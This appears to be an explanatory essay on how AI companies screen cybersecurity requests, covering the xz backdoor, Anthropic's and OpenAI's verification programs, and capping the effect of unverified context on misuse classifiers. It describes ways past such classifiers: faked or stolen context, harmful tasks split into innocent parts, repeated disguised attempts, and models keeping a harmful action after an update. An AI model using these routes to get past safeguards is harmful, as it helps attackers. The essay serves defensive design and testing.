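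The operator no longer has to repeat the build, but it has to trust whoever runs the build service and holds the signing key. If that is the requester, the signed record is no better evidence than the requester's own word. To forge a record from an independent company that compiles code for many customers, the requester would have to break into that company.

Both methods can prove that a program came from a particular source. They can't prove that the person asking has permission, because the result is the same for an owner, a thief or a stranger. They also can't prove good purpose, since someone who writes ransomware and compiles it carefully will have a fully reproducible build and an accurate provenance record.

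### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on some of his Linux machines were taking half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz, a compression program that Linux distributions rely on to unpack other software. Someone had put a backdoor into xz that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines.

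The xz backdoor was the work of one of the project's maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes how this person spent three years earning trust with legitimate contributions and inserting the backdoor piece by piece.

The public repository contained some of the harmful code, hidden in test files. A compression program needs compressed files for testing, and nobody expects to be able to read those. But nothing in the repository activated the code. For versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, Jia Tan also prepared and signed release files, the packaged copies of the source that many distributions compile. These contained an altered build script that extracted the hidden code and added it to the finished program. Freund stressed in his report to the oss-sec mailing list that the altered script was only in the release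 files.

The case involved source code, build files and even helpful comments in the altered script, all from a real project. Four checks on these files would have given very different results:

| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Verify the signature on the release files | Valid |
| Compile the release files and compare with the distributed program | Match, with the backdoor in both |
| Compare the release files with the repository | Different, but so are many honest releases |
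| Compile both and compare the two programs | Different, if the backdoor was active |

The signature was valid because the attacker was authorized to sign. Recompiling the release files would also have produced a match, since a reproducible build reproduces whatever is in the source, including a backdoor.

Comparing the release files with the repository would have revealed the altered script, but also many harmless differences. Russ Cox's *The xz attack shell script* explains that projects often add certain build scripts only to their release files. xz did this too, so the attacker's addition was in a place where people expected extra files. Malka adds that maintainers include ready-made manual pages, and that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, regards such differences as a feature. An operator who treated every difference as suspicious would flag many honest projects.

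Malka proposes the fourth check. Extra manual pages don't change the compiled program, so if nobody has tampered with the release files, both sources should produce the same result. Because xz can be built reproducibly, a difference would have been a strong warning. The check relies on a copy of the source that the maintainer didn't package. GitHub, which hosted the project, generates an archive of the repository for each release, and an attacker would have to compromise GitHub to alter that archive.

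This check has practical problems too. Malka works on NixOS, a Linux distribution that also shipped the malicious version. NixOS normally uses GitHub's archives, but it builds xz before it has the tools needed to compile the repository version, and some of those tools depend on xz. Malka therefore suggests compiling xz a second time once the tools are available. Another problem is that the altered script checked whether it was running on one of the distributions it targeted, so a comparison made on another system might have found no difference.

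The database project PostgreSQL avoids part of this problem by making its release files reproducible, so anyone can regenerate them from the public source. This works only if the maintainers choose to do it, and a malicious maintainer has a strong incentive not to.

If Jia Tan had also put the altered script in the public repository, all four checks would have passed. Reproducible builds would still have helped a little, by forcing the attacker to put the whole backdoor where other developers might read it.

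Checking permission would not have helped an AI company either, because Jia Tan really was authorized to work on xz.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Because project files can't prove permission, AI companies have started checking the people who ask. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. The program relaxes those safeguards for approved users, and in October 2026 it went from one level of access to three.

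| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

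All three levels include Anthropic's most capable models, and some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level.

Individuals show a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, they need evidence of relevant work. For example, a company with its own testing team can show that it has run a paid bug bounty program for at least a year. A testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

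Anthropic asks applicants for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This comes close to verified context. But Anthropic relies on applicants' word that they have the required security controls and, for in-house testing teams, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It can therefore learn much more about who applicants are than about whether they have permission to attack a particular system on a given day.

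By default, approval covers only an organization's own code, products and systems, along with independent bug bounty research. A security firm that wants to use the model for its customers needs separate approval for each service. These rules narrow what an approved user may do, but they don't by themselves stop someone from submitting a competitor's program and calling it their own.

Honest applicants who prove their identity may still be refused access because of where they work or whom they work for. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organization to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

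### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI introduced a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the program was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI said it wanted to rely on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time, because it didn't think it should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Anthropic was much more selective with Mythos Preview, its strongest model at that point. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organizations were getting access to it.

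The two programs have since become more alike. OpenAI's program, now called Daybreak, has two levels, Blue for defensive work and Red for advanced testing. Individuals can't apply for Red or for Anthropic's higher levels. For Blue, they need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key. The key is a small device that proves the account's owner is present at login.

For individuals, the programs differ most in which models have relaxed safeguards. Anthropic's Defense Access relaxes them on its newest Mythos and Opus models. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards for Blue users, so an independent researcher on Blue gets fewer refusals only from older models.

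The step from Blue to Red can matter far more than the step from ordinary access to Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test with requests for advanced attack techniques. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only with Red, completed 95.0%. Blue relaxes the separate screening of requests, but the general model still refuses this kind of work because of its training. For the most dangerous requests, nearly all the protection therefore depends on who gets Red. The test didn't cover routine defensive tasks, where Blue should help more.

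OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that wider access requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorization. Both companies have made the most progress on identifying users, but they still rely largely on promises and monitoring for targets and authorization. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced in November, describes a restricted model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That should prevent accidents, but a dishonest researcher can still include systems they aren't authorized to test.

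### When a check separates honest users from misusers

A check is useful if honest users can afford to pass it and misusers can't pass it for less than the access is worth to them. Let c be the cost of passing and v the value of access, with h for an honest user and m for a misuser. The condition is

c_h ≤ v_h and c_m > v_m.

If the first part fails, honest users don't apply. If the second fails, misusers do.

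Typing "I am authorized" costs everyone the same, almost nothing, so it fails the second part. An identity check is more promising because it can cost misusers much more than honest users, even though both fill in the same form. A misuser who gives a real name risks prosecution. If f is the effort of applying, q the chance of getting caught, and L the loss that would follow, then

c_m = f + q × L.

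Suppose applying takes $100 worth of effort, and a misuser who applies under their own name has a 20% chance of getting caught and losing $50,000. Their expected cost is $100 + 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,100. The table covers other applicants, also with made-up numbers.

| Applicant | Value of access | Cost of passing | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security employee | $1,000 | $100 | Yes |
| Volunteer who maintains a small project | $80 | $100 | No |
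| Misuser with their own name | $5,000 | $10,100 | No |
| Misuser with a stolen account | $5,000 | $600 | Yes |
| Well-funded group that places an insider | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | Yes |

The check works for the security employee and the misuser who applies under their own name, and fails for the other three.

As with project files, the best requirements are ones that honest users have already met. A testing firm with years of published work can prove it in minutes, while someone faking that record has to spend years building it or steal one. Anthropic lets smaller firms without an accreditation qualify if their business registration is at least a year old, among other conditions. An impostor would have to wait a year or take over an existing company to meet that condition. But Microsoft found that criminals have obtained software certificates by impersonating registered businesses, so a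 registration number alone is weak evidence.

No fixed requirement will deter everyone, because access is worth much more to some misusers than to others. Jia Tan worked on xz for three years, far more effort than an ordinary criminal could justify, but whoever was behind the name evidently considered it worthwhile.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

An identity check can't stop someone who steals an approved account, and the more an approval allows, the more the account is worth stealing.

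This explains why the companies' requirements include so much ordinary account security. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. It currently makes Defense Access users replace their API keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Organizations with Red Team Access must also use devices they control and restrict outgoing network connections. OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list.

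These measures make theft harder, but they don't stop an insider, who has the right device, the right login and a real name that passed the check. Anthropic requires background checks for its two higher levels and limits the number of approved users. Limiting the number helps because each additional user raises the chance that at least one would misuse the access. If one approved employee in 1,000 would do so, independently of the others, the chance for a group of n people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

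| Approved users | Chance of at least one misuser |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% |
| 75 | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Defense Access has no default limit, so a large company could approve thousands of people. This is easier to justify because the level allows less dangerous work.

How much an approval allows in practice depends on the model and its classifiers as well as the written rules. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reports getting approval within days in April and then still being able to get help that the program prohibited. Helton also thought the vetting was weak. This is one user's experience with an older model, six months before Anthropic revised the program, so it can't show how the current version performs. But it illustrates the risk that an approval that lowers the score for every cybersecurity request will also clear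 requests that no approval should cover.

Helton compares the program with the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. Banks verify who opens an account, learn what that customer normally does, and watch high-risk customers more closely. Learning what is normal is the most useful step against stolen accounts and insiders, because it continues after the account opens. If an account that has analysed malware for a year suddenly starts testing a hospital's login page, the operator has a reason to look, whether the account was stolen or its owner is misusing it.

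### Privacy

To watch for such changes, an operator has to keep records of what people do. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse, and OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access for customers whose data it doesn't keep. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this arrangement as more surveillance in exchange for models without their filters.

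The identity check also depends partly on monitoring. In the example above, a misuser who applied under their own name had a 20% chance of being caught. If the operator kept no records and the chance fell to 5%, the expected cost would be $100 + 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,600, which is less than the $5,000 the access is worth to the misuser.

The records can themselves be dangerous. Security teams work with passwords, customer data and descriptions of unfixed flaws, and a large collection of this material would be very attractive to an attacker. A testing firm may also have promised its customers not to share it.

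Anthropic already makes an exception for organizations that have a data retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, and it plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI requires Private Safety Processing when customers use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention. These options are aimed at organizations, so an individual who doesn't want Anthropic to keep their work apparently has to stay out of the program.

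### Independent researchers

Large companies can prove themselves most easily because they already have registration numbers, security certificates and staff to fill in forms. An independent penetration tester can't get Red Team Access as an individual, however skilled they are. A one-person company might qualify if it was recently credited with discovering a security flaw, but without that or similar proof, a small firm needs at least two certified testers.

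O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that restricting access to models leaves a security gap in the software everyone uses. Large companies get a head start with the restricted models, but their products depend on open-source projects whose maintainers have no corporate security budget. Those maintainers have to deal with whatever flaws other people's AI tools find. O'Shei still considers the restrictions practical, because unrestricted access would invite misuse faster than maintainers could review code.

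The gap has narrowed. Anthropic invites open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters to apply individually for Defense Access, which covers checking whether a reported flaw is real. But a maintainer who wants to know how much damage the flaw could do may need to write an exploit, which Anthropic lists under Red Team Access.

An AI company can also help a project without giving anyone direct access to a less restricted model. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models if they sign up. OpenAI said in April that its free scanning had reached over 1,000 projects. If the results go only to a project's maintainers, the company just has to find out who maintains the project, which is usually public, rather than judge the intentions of everyone who might want to scan the code. But a maintainer can also be an attacker.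 In early 2024, the results for xz would have gone to Jia Tan, the maintainer who planted a backdoor in it.

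## Limiting the effect of context and testing the result

Identity checks leave out people who can't or won't go through them, such as a volunteer who finds applying more trouble than the access is worth. An operator can still give some weight to the context these people supply, provided it limits what an attacker could gain by supplying the same context.

### A cap on the effect of context

Suppose a classifier flags any request with at least a 5% chance (odds of 1:19) of being misuse. One request has odds of 1:4 on its own, but it comes with project files that, judging by past requests, divide the odds by eight. The odds fall to 1:32, or about 3%, and the request passes. If the operator caps the effect of unverified context at a factor of two, the odds fall only to 1:8, or 11%, and the classifier flags the request. Under the same cap, another request's odds fall from 1:12 to 1:24, or 4%,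 and it passes.

In general, with a cap of k,

new odds = odds without context × max(likelihood ratio, 1/k).

With a cap of two, context can clear only requests whose probability of misuse without the context is between 5% and 9.5%. With no cap, the same files could clear requests with a probability of up to about 30%.

An example with 1,800 requests that the classifier would flag if it ignored context shows the downside of this. Of these, 1,300 are borderline, with 1:12 odds of misuse, and 500 are more suspicious, with 1:4 odds, so each group contains 100 misuses. As in the earlier example, 80% of legitimate requests and 10% of misuses come with project files.

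| Rule | False alarms | Misuses caught now | Misuses caught if all misusers attach files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore context | 1,600 | 200 | 200 |
| Cap its effect at two | 640 | 190 | 100 |
| Let it divide the odds by eight | 320 | 180 | 0 |
| Ignore context and raise the threshold to 9.5% | 400 | 100 | 100 |

The cap removes 60% of the false alarms, and attackers who fake files can get only borderline misuses through. But if every misuser attaches files, the operator would do better to ignore context and raise the threshold, which catches the same 100 misuses with 240 fewer false alarms. The cap is worth having only if enough misusers don't attach files. If half of them do, it catches 145 misuses, 45 more than the higher threshold, and the operator has to decide whether those 45 justify 240 more false alarms.

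The cap also has to apply to all the unverified context combined. If source code, build files and a manual can each halve the odds, the three together can divide them by eight, and the request at 1:4 passes again.

The spam filter SpamAssassin had this problem in 2003. It adds up points from many rules and flags a message at 5.0. Version 2.50 subtracted up to 6.6 points for signs of ordinary mail, such as a header naming a particular mail program, which anyone can forge. In SA Bugzilla's *Some negative scores too low in 2.50 evolved scores* (2003), a thread on the project's bug tracker, a user warned that these scores would tempt spammers. The filter also treated messages with very low totals as examples of legitimate mail to learn from, so a forged header could make it misjudge later messages too. Others soon reported spam with forged headers and totals below zero.

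The developers considered limiting forgeable rules to −3 points each and hard-to-forge rules to −6. Skoll (2003), in *Negative scores*, pointed out that a spammer could still trigger many small rules at once, and suggested cancelling all of them whenever a message triggered four or more. Someone in the bug tracker thread proposed limiting the total to −5, but even that limit would have let through a message with nine points' worth of spam signs.

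Version 2.54 used scores calculated under the limits for single rules, but for version 2.60 the developers decided to drop forgeable reassuring rules. Findlay (2003), one of the developers, wrote that only the filter's learned word statistics and two outside schemes that vouched for senders could still lower a score. One argument in the thread was that forgeable rules with very small scores wouldn't be very effective, and people would complain about them anyway. The same objection applies to any tight cap, because it leaves honest users, as well as attackers, with almost no benefit.

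Malware research shows that limiting the weight of each piece of evidence can achieve little. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) describes a version of the Android detector Drebin in which no feature can have a large weight. An attacker who knew everything about the ordinary version could cut its detection rate to 60% by changing two features. The same attack on the limited version took 15 changes, and that version was only slightly less accurate when not under attack. But when Herzog and colleagues let attackers add up to 100 pieces of harmless code, the attacker with full knowledge got all the malware past both versions. An attacker who knew nothing and added code at random got 68.5% past the limited version and 66.8% past the ordinary one.

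There is some theoretical support for caps. In the 1960s the statistician Peter Huber studied how to choose between two hypotheses when some of the data may be corrupt. The usual test multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations, so a single ratio close to zero can ruin the result, as *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) explains. Huber's test first limits each ratio:

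max{c′, min{c″, p₁(x)/p₀(x)}}.

Here p₁(x)/p₀(x) is the likelihood ratio of observation x, and c′ and c″ are the lower and upper limits. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Huber proved that with the right limits no other test does better in the worst case. The lower limit works like a cap on reassuring context. However, the right limits depend on how much of the data is corrupt. An operator doesn't know this, and an attacker who puts together a project folder can fake every file in it.

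Forensic scientists limit likelihood ratios for a different reason, to avoid overstating their evidence. SWGDAM's *Guidelines for Reporting Likelihood Ratios*, written for DNA laboratories, let a laboratory set an upper limit on the ratios it reports. *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* tests three ways of moving a ratio towards the neutral value of one, which matters mainly when data are scarce. An AI company may have only a few dozen confirmed misuses. If one of 50 came with project files, compared with 80% of legitimate requests, the estimated ratio is 0.02 / 0.80 = 1/40. If three of the 50 did, it would be about 1/13. A cap keeps the company from relying on that difference.

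A language-model classifier doesn't multiply ratios, so the operator has to apply the cap from outside. It can do this by relaxing the earlier rule of scoring a request x with and without its context c and keeping the higher score:

odds*(x, c) = max{odds(x, c), odds(x)/k}.

Setting k = 1 gives the earlier rule again. Any larger cap needs a classifier whose scores behave like real probabilities.

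Telling the model that the context is unverified would be easier, but the effect is hard to predict. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) gave language models scenarios with one safe action, then added an update that made that action harmful. For example, leaving a running process alone becomes dangerous if the process is encrypting a file server. In cases they had first got right, seven models stuck with the old action 25.0% of the time on average. When the prompt described the update as unverified, the average rose to 44.4%, and one model's rate rose from 17.2% to 78.1%. Because the effect varies so much between models, an operator can't rely on such a statement to cap the influence of context at a known level.

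### A floor for the most harmful requests

A cap on the odds takes no account of how much harm a misuse would do. A request with a 7% chance of being misuse might concern a hobbyist's website or the controls of a power station. An operator that weighs the two kinds of error should flag a request if

odds of misuse × harm from misuse ≥ cost of a false alarm.

A threshold of 1:19 is right if a misuse does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a misuse would do 100,000 times as much harm, the threshold is 1:100,000, and a request with 1:4 odds of misuse could pass only if context divided those odds by 25,000. No unverified document should count for that much, so the operator may as well set a floor, a rule that no context lowers the flag for such requests, as Anthropic does with the prohibited category on Fable 5.

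The objection to a floor is that some defenders need the prohibited techniques for legitimate work, and no explanation can get them access. The broader the prohibited category, the closer a floor comes to ignoring context altogether.

Attackers can also try to make a request look as if it belongs in a less harmful category. The classifier therefore has to choose the category from the request alone. Otherwise, an explanation could move a request from the prohibited category to a dual-use one and so lower its flag. Even a strict floor covers only requests that the classifier recognizes, and Brown and colleagues found that harmful tasks are hard to recognize once someone has split them into innocent-looking questions.

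### Using context to choose a response

An operator can also reduce the harm a flag does to honest users. Skoll advised mail administrators to set almost all reassuring rules to zero, but warned that this might not work on systems that discard flagged mail. Skoll's own product tolerated false positives relatively well. If a flag leads to a response milder than refusal, the classifier depends less on reassuring context, and the operator can use unverified context to help choose the response without fully clearing the request.

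A model could give a safer partial answer. For example, someone who asks for flaws in a program and attaches its source code could get a description of each flaw and a fix, but no working exploit. This would give an honest developer most of what they need, but it would also help a skilled attacker. Anthropic notes that people can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or security patches. An attacker can also combine partial answers to several requests.

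The system could instead ask the user a question, such as who owns the program. This helps honest users who hadn't thought to explain themselves. But attackers can lie, and they can learn from the question what kind of explanation is relevant. Questions work best when the operator can check the answers.

Human reviewers can notice things that a classifier misses, but their time is limited. In the example above, a cap of two clears 970 borderline requests that come with files. If reviewers spent five minutes on each one instead, they would need about 81 hours to look for ten misuses, and they would often have only the same files to judge by. An attacker with many accounts could send thousands of borderline requests to overload them. The operator would then have to let some requests through unread or make honest users wait.

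Attackers may also try to avoid review. In Herzog and colleagues' experiments, they did this by adding harmless code until a detector was confident. A cap on the effect of context makes this harder, because context can't then turn a very suspicious request into a confident pass.

All of these responses still allow repeated attempts. If a disguised request succeeds 10% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The operator can carry suspicion over from one attempt to the next, so a user can't clear a flagged request by resending it with a manual. But honest users also try again after a refusal, often with a better explanation, and attackers can open new accounts.

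### The paired-context test

To measure how much context affects a classifier, testers can hold the request fixed and change only what comes with it.

| Context | What testers attach | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing | The classifier's decision on the request alone |
| Genuine | The real files for the program in the request | The benefit to honest users, and to attackers who have real files |
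| Irrelevant | Real files of similar length on another subject | The effect of length and format |
| Mismatched | Plausible files that belong to a different program | Whether the classifier checks that the files fit |

Testers should run all four versions with both legitimate and harmful requests, and write down the right decision for each version beforehand. They should also repeat some versions unchanged, because a language model may give a different answer the second time.

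She and colleagues used pairs in which the right decision stayed the same, so every changed verdict was a sign of instability. A classifier that ignored context completely would get a perfect score on that test, so an operator also needs pairs like Choi and Kwon's, in which the right decision changes with the context. In 24 of their scenarios, an AI agent's usual action had become harmful. Three guardrails that judged only the action caught none of them, while a control that also received the facts of the situation caught all 24.

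For some dual-use requests, the right decision depends on whether the requester has permission, which the files can't show. If genuine files lead the classifier to clear such a request, testers should record the change twice, as a corrected false alarm for an honest requester and as a missed misuse for an attacker.

Testers should count how many requests get a different decision when context is added, because totals can hide these changes. Suppose a classifier flags 900 of 1,000 harmful requests on their own and 880 when they come with project files. Recall falls by only two percentage points, but the files may have cleared 120 requests and caused the classifier to flag the 100 it had missed. An attacker who can try each request both ways gets all 220 through, so recall against that attacker is 78%.

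It also matters whether a verdict changes for the better or the worse. When She and colleagues tested guardrails on models' answers instead of users' requests, adding Wikipedia passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts. They checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. In their test on harmful requests, one guardrail's share of changes for the worse rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten, so testers should also vary the amount of context.

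Testing with fixed contexts can't show what happens when attackers adapt. The operator should therefore let testers search for context that gets misuse past the classifier. It should also state what the testers know about the classifier, whether they see its scores, how many attempts they get and how much context they may attach. A result means little without these details, since the limited version of Drebin looked strong only against attackers who could make few changes.

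Testers also have to check whether the model's answer still helps with the harmful task. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks gives the lowest rating to any technique that helps attackers no more than their existing tools do, no matter how easy it is to use.

Test results should include both recall and the false positive rate, since an operator can improve either one alone by moving the threshold. They should also include both figures for each kind of task, because Liu and colleagues found that the trade-off between security and usefulness differed considerably between areas of use.

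### Why average accuracy hides the weakness

Misuse is rare in ordinary traffic, so a classifier can stop catching most of it with little change in overall accuracy. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, recall fell from 90% to 5%, but accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 78.5%. A test on traffic from before the attackers adapted would not have shown even this small drop.

Choi and Kwon found a similar gap. In scenarios about competing claims on a limited resource, all 12 of their models chose the right action more than 90% of the time before the update. After it, they stuck with the old action in 13.7% to 90.0% of those cases, depending on the model. The models' scores on the original scenarios barely reflected this difference.

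Testing only on ordinary mail would have led SpamAssassin's developers to keep the scores that spammers were exploiting. On about 30,000 messages, the new scores with limits did slightly worse than the old ones. Recall fell from 87.7% to 86.7%, and false positives rose from four to five. According to SA Bugzilla, one developer then tried both sets of scores on 158 spam messages that the filter had missed. The old scores gave 13 of them negative totals, while the new ones gave none. The average total rose from 4.47 to 5.54, above the threshold for a flag. This sample somewhat favours the new scores, because the messages in it had already got past the old ones.

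### Five designs compared

In the table, E marks entries based on experiments and R marks entries based on reasoning. Most of the experiments involved spam filters, malware detectors or guardrails facing other kinds of attack, so the effects may be larger or smaller for a classifier that screens requests to an AI model.

| Design | Attacks stopped | Attacks left | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
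| Ignore context | Faked or stolen context (R) | Harm that only the context reveals (E); tasks split into innocent-looking parts (E) | False alarms that genuine context would have prevented (E) |
| Trust context | Misuse by people who don't bother to fake it (R) | Added harmless content (E) | Few false alarms for people with files, more for people without them (R) |
| Cap its effect | Faked context on very suspicious requests, if the cap covers the total (R) | Faked context on borderline requests (R); many small additions, if the cap covers only single pieces (E) | False alarms on legitimate requests that look very suspicious (R); slightly lower accuracy (E) |
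| Require verification | False claims and invented files (R) | Stolen accounts, impostors and insiders (R, supported by real cases) | Paperwork, delays, less privacy and the exclusion of some individuals (R) |
| Monotone scoring | Attacks that only add content, if additions can't lower any feature (E, with a proof) | Removing or replacing suspicious features (E); alarming text planted in files that honest users need to analyse (R) | No benefit from reassuring evidence (R); F1 lower by 20% to 65% in one study of malware (E) |
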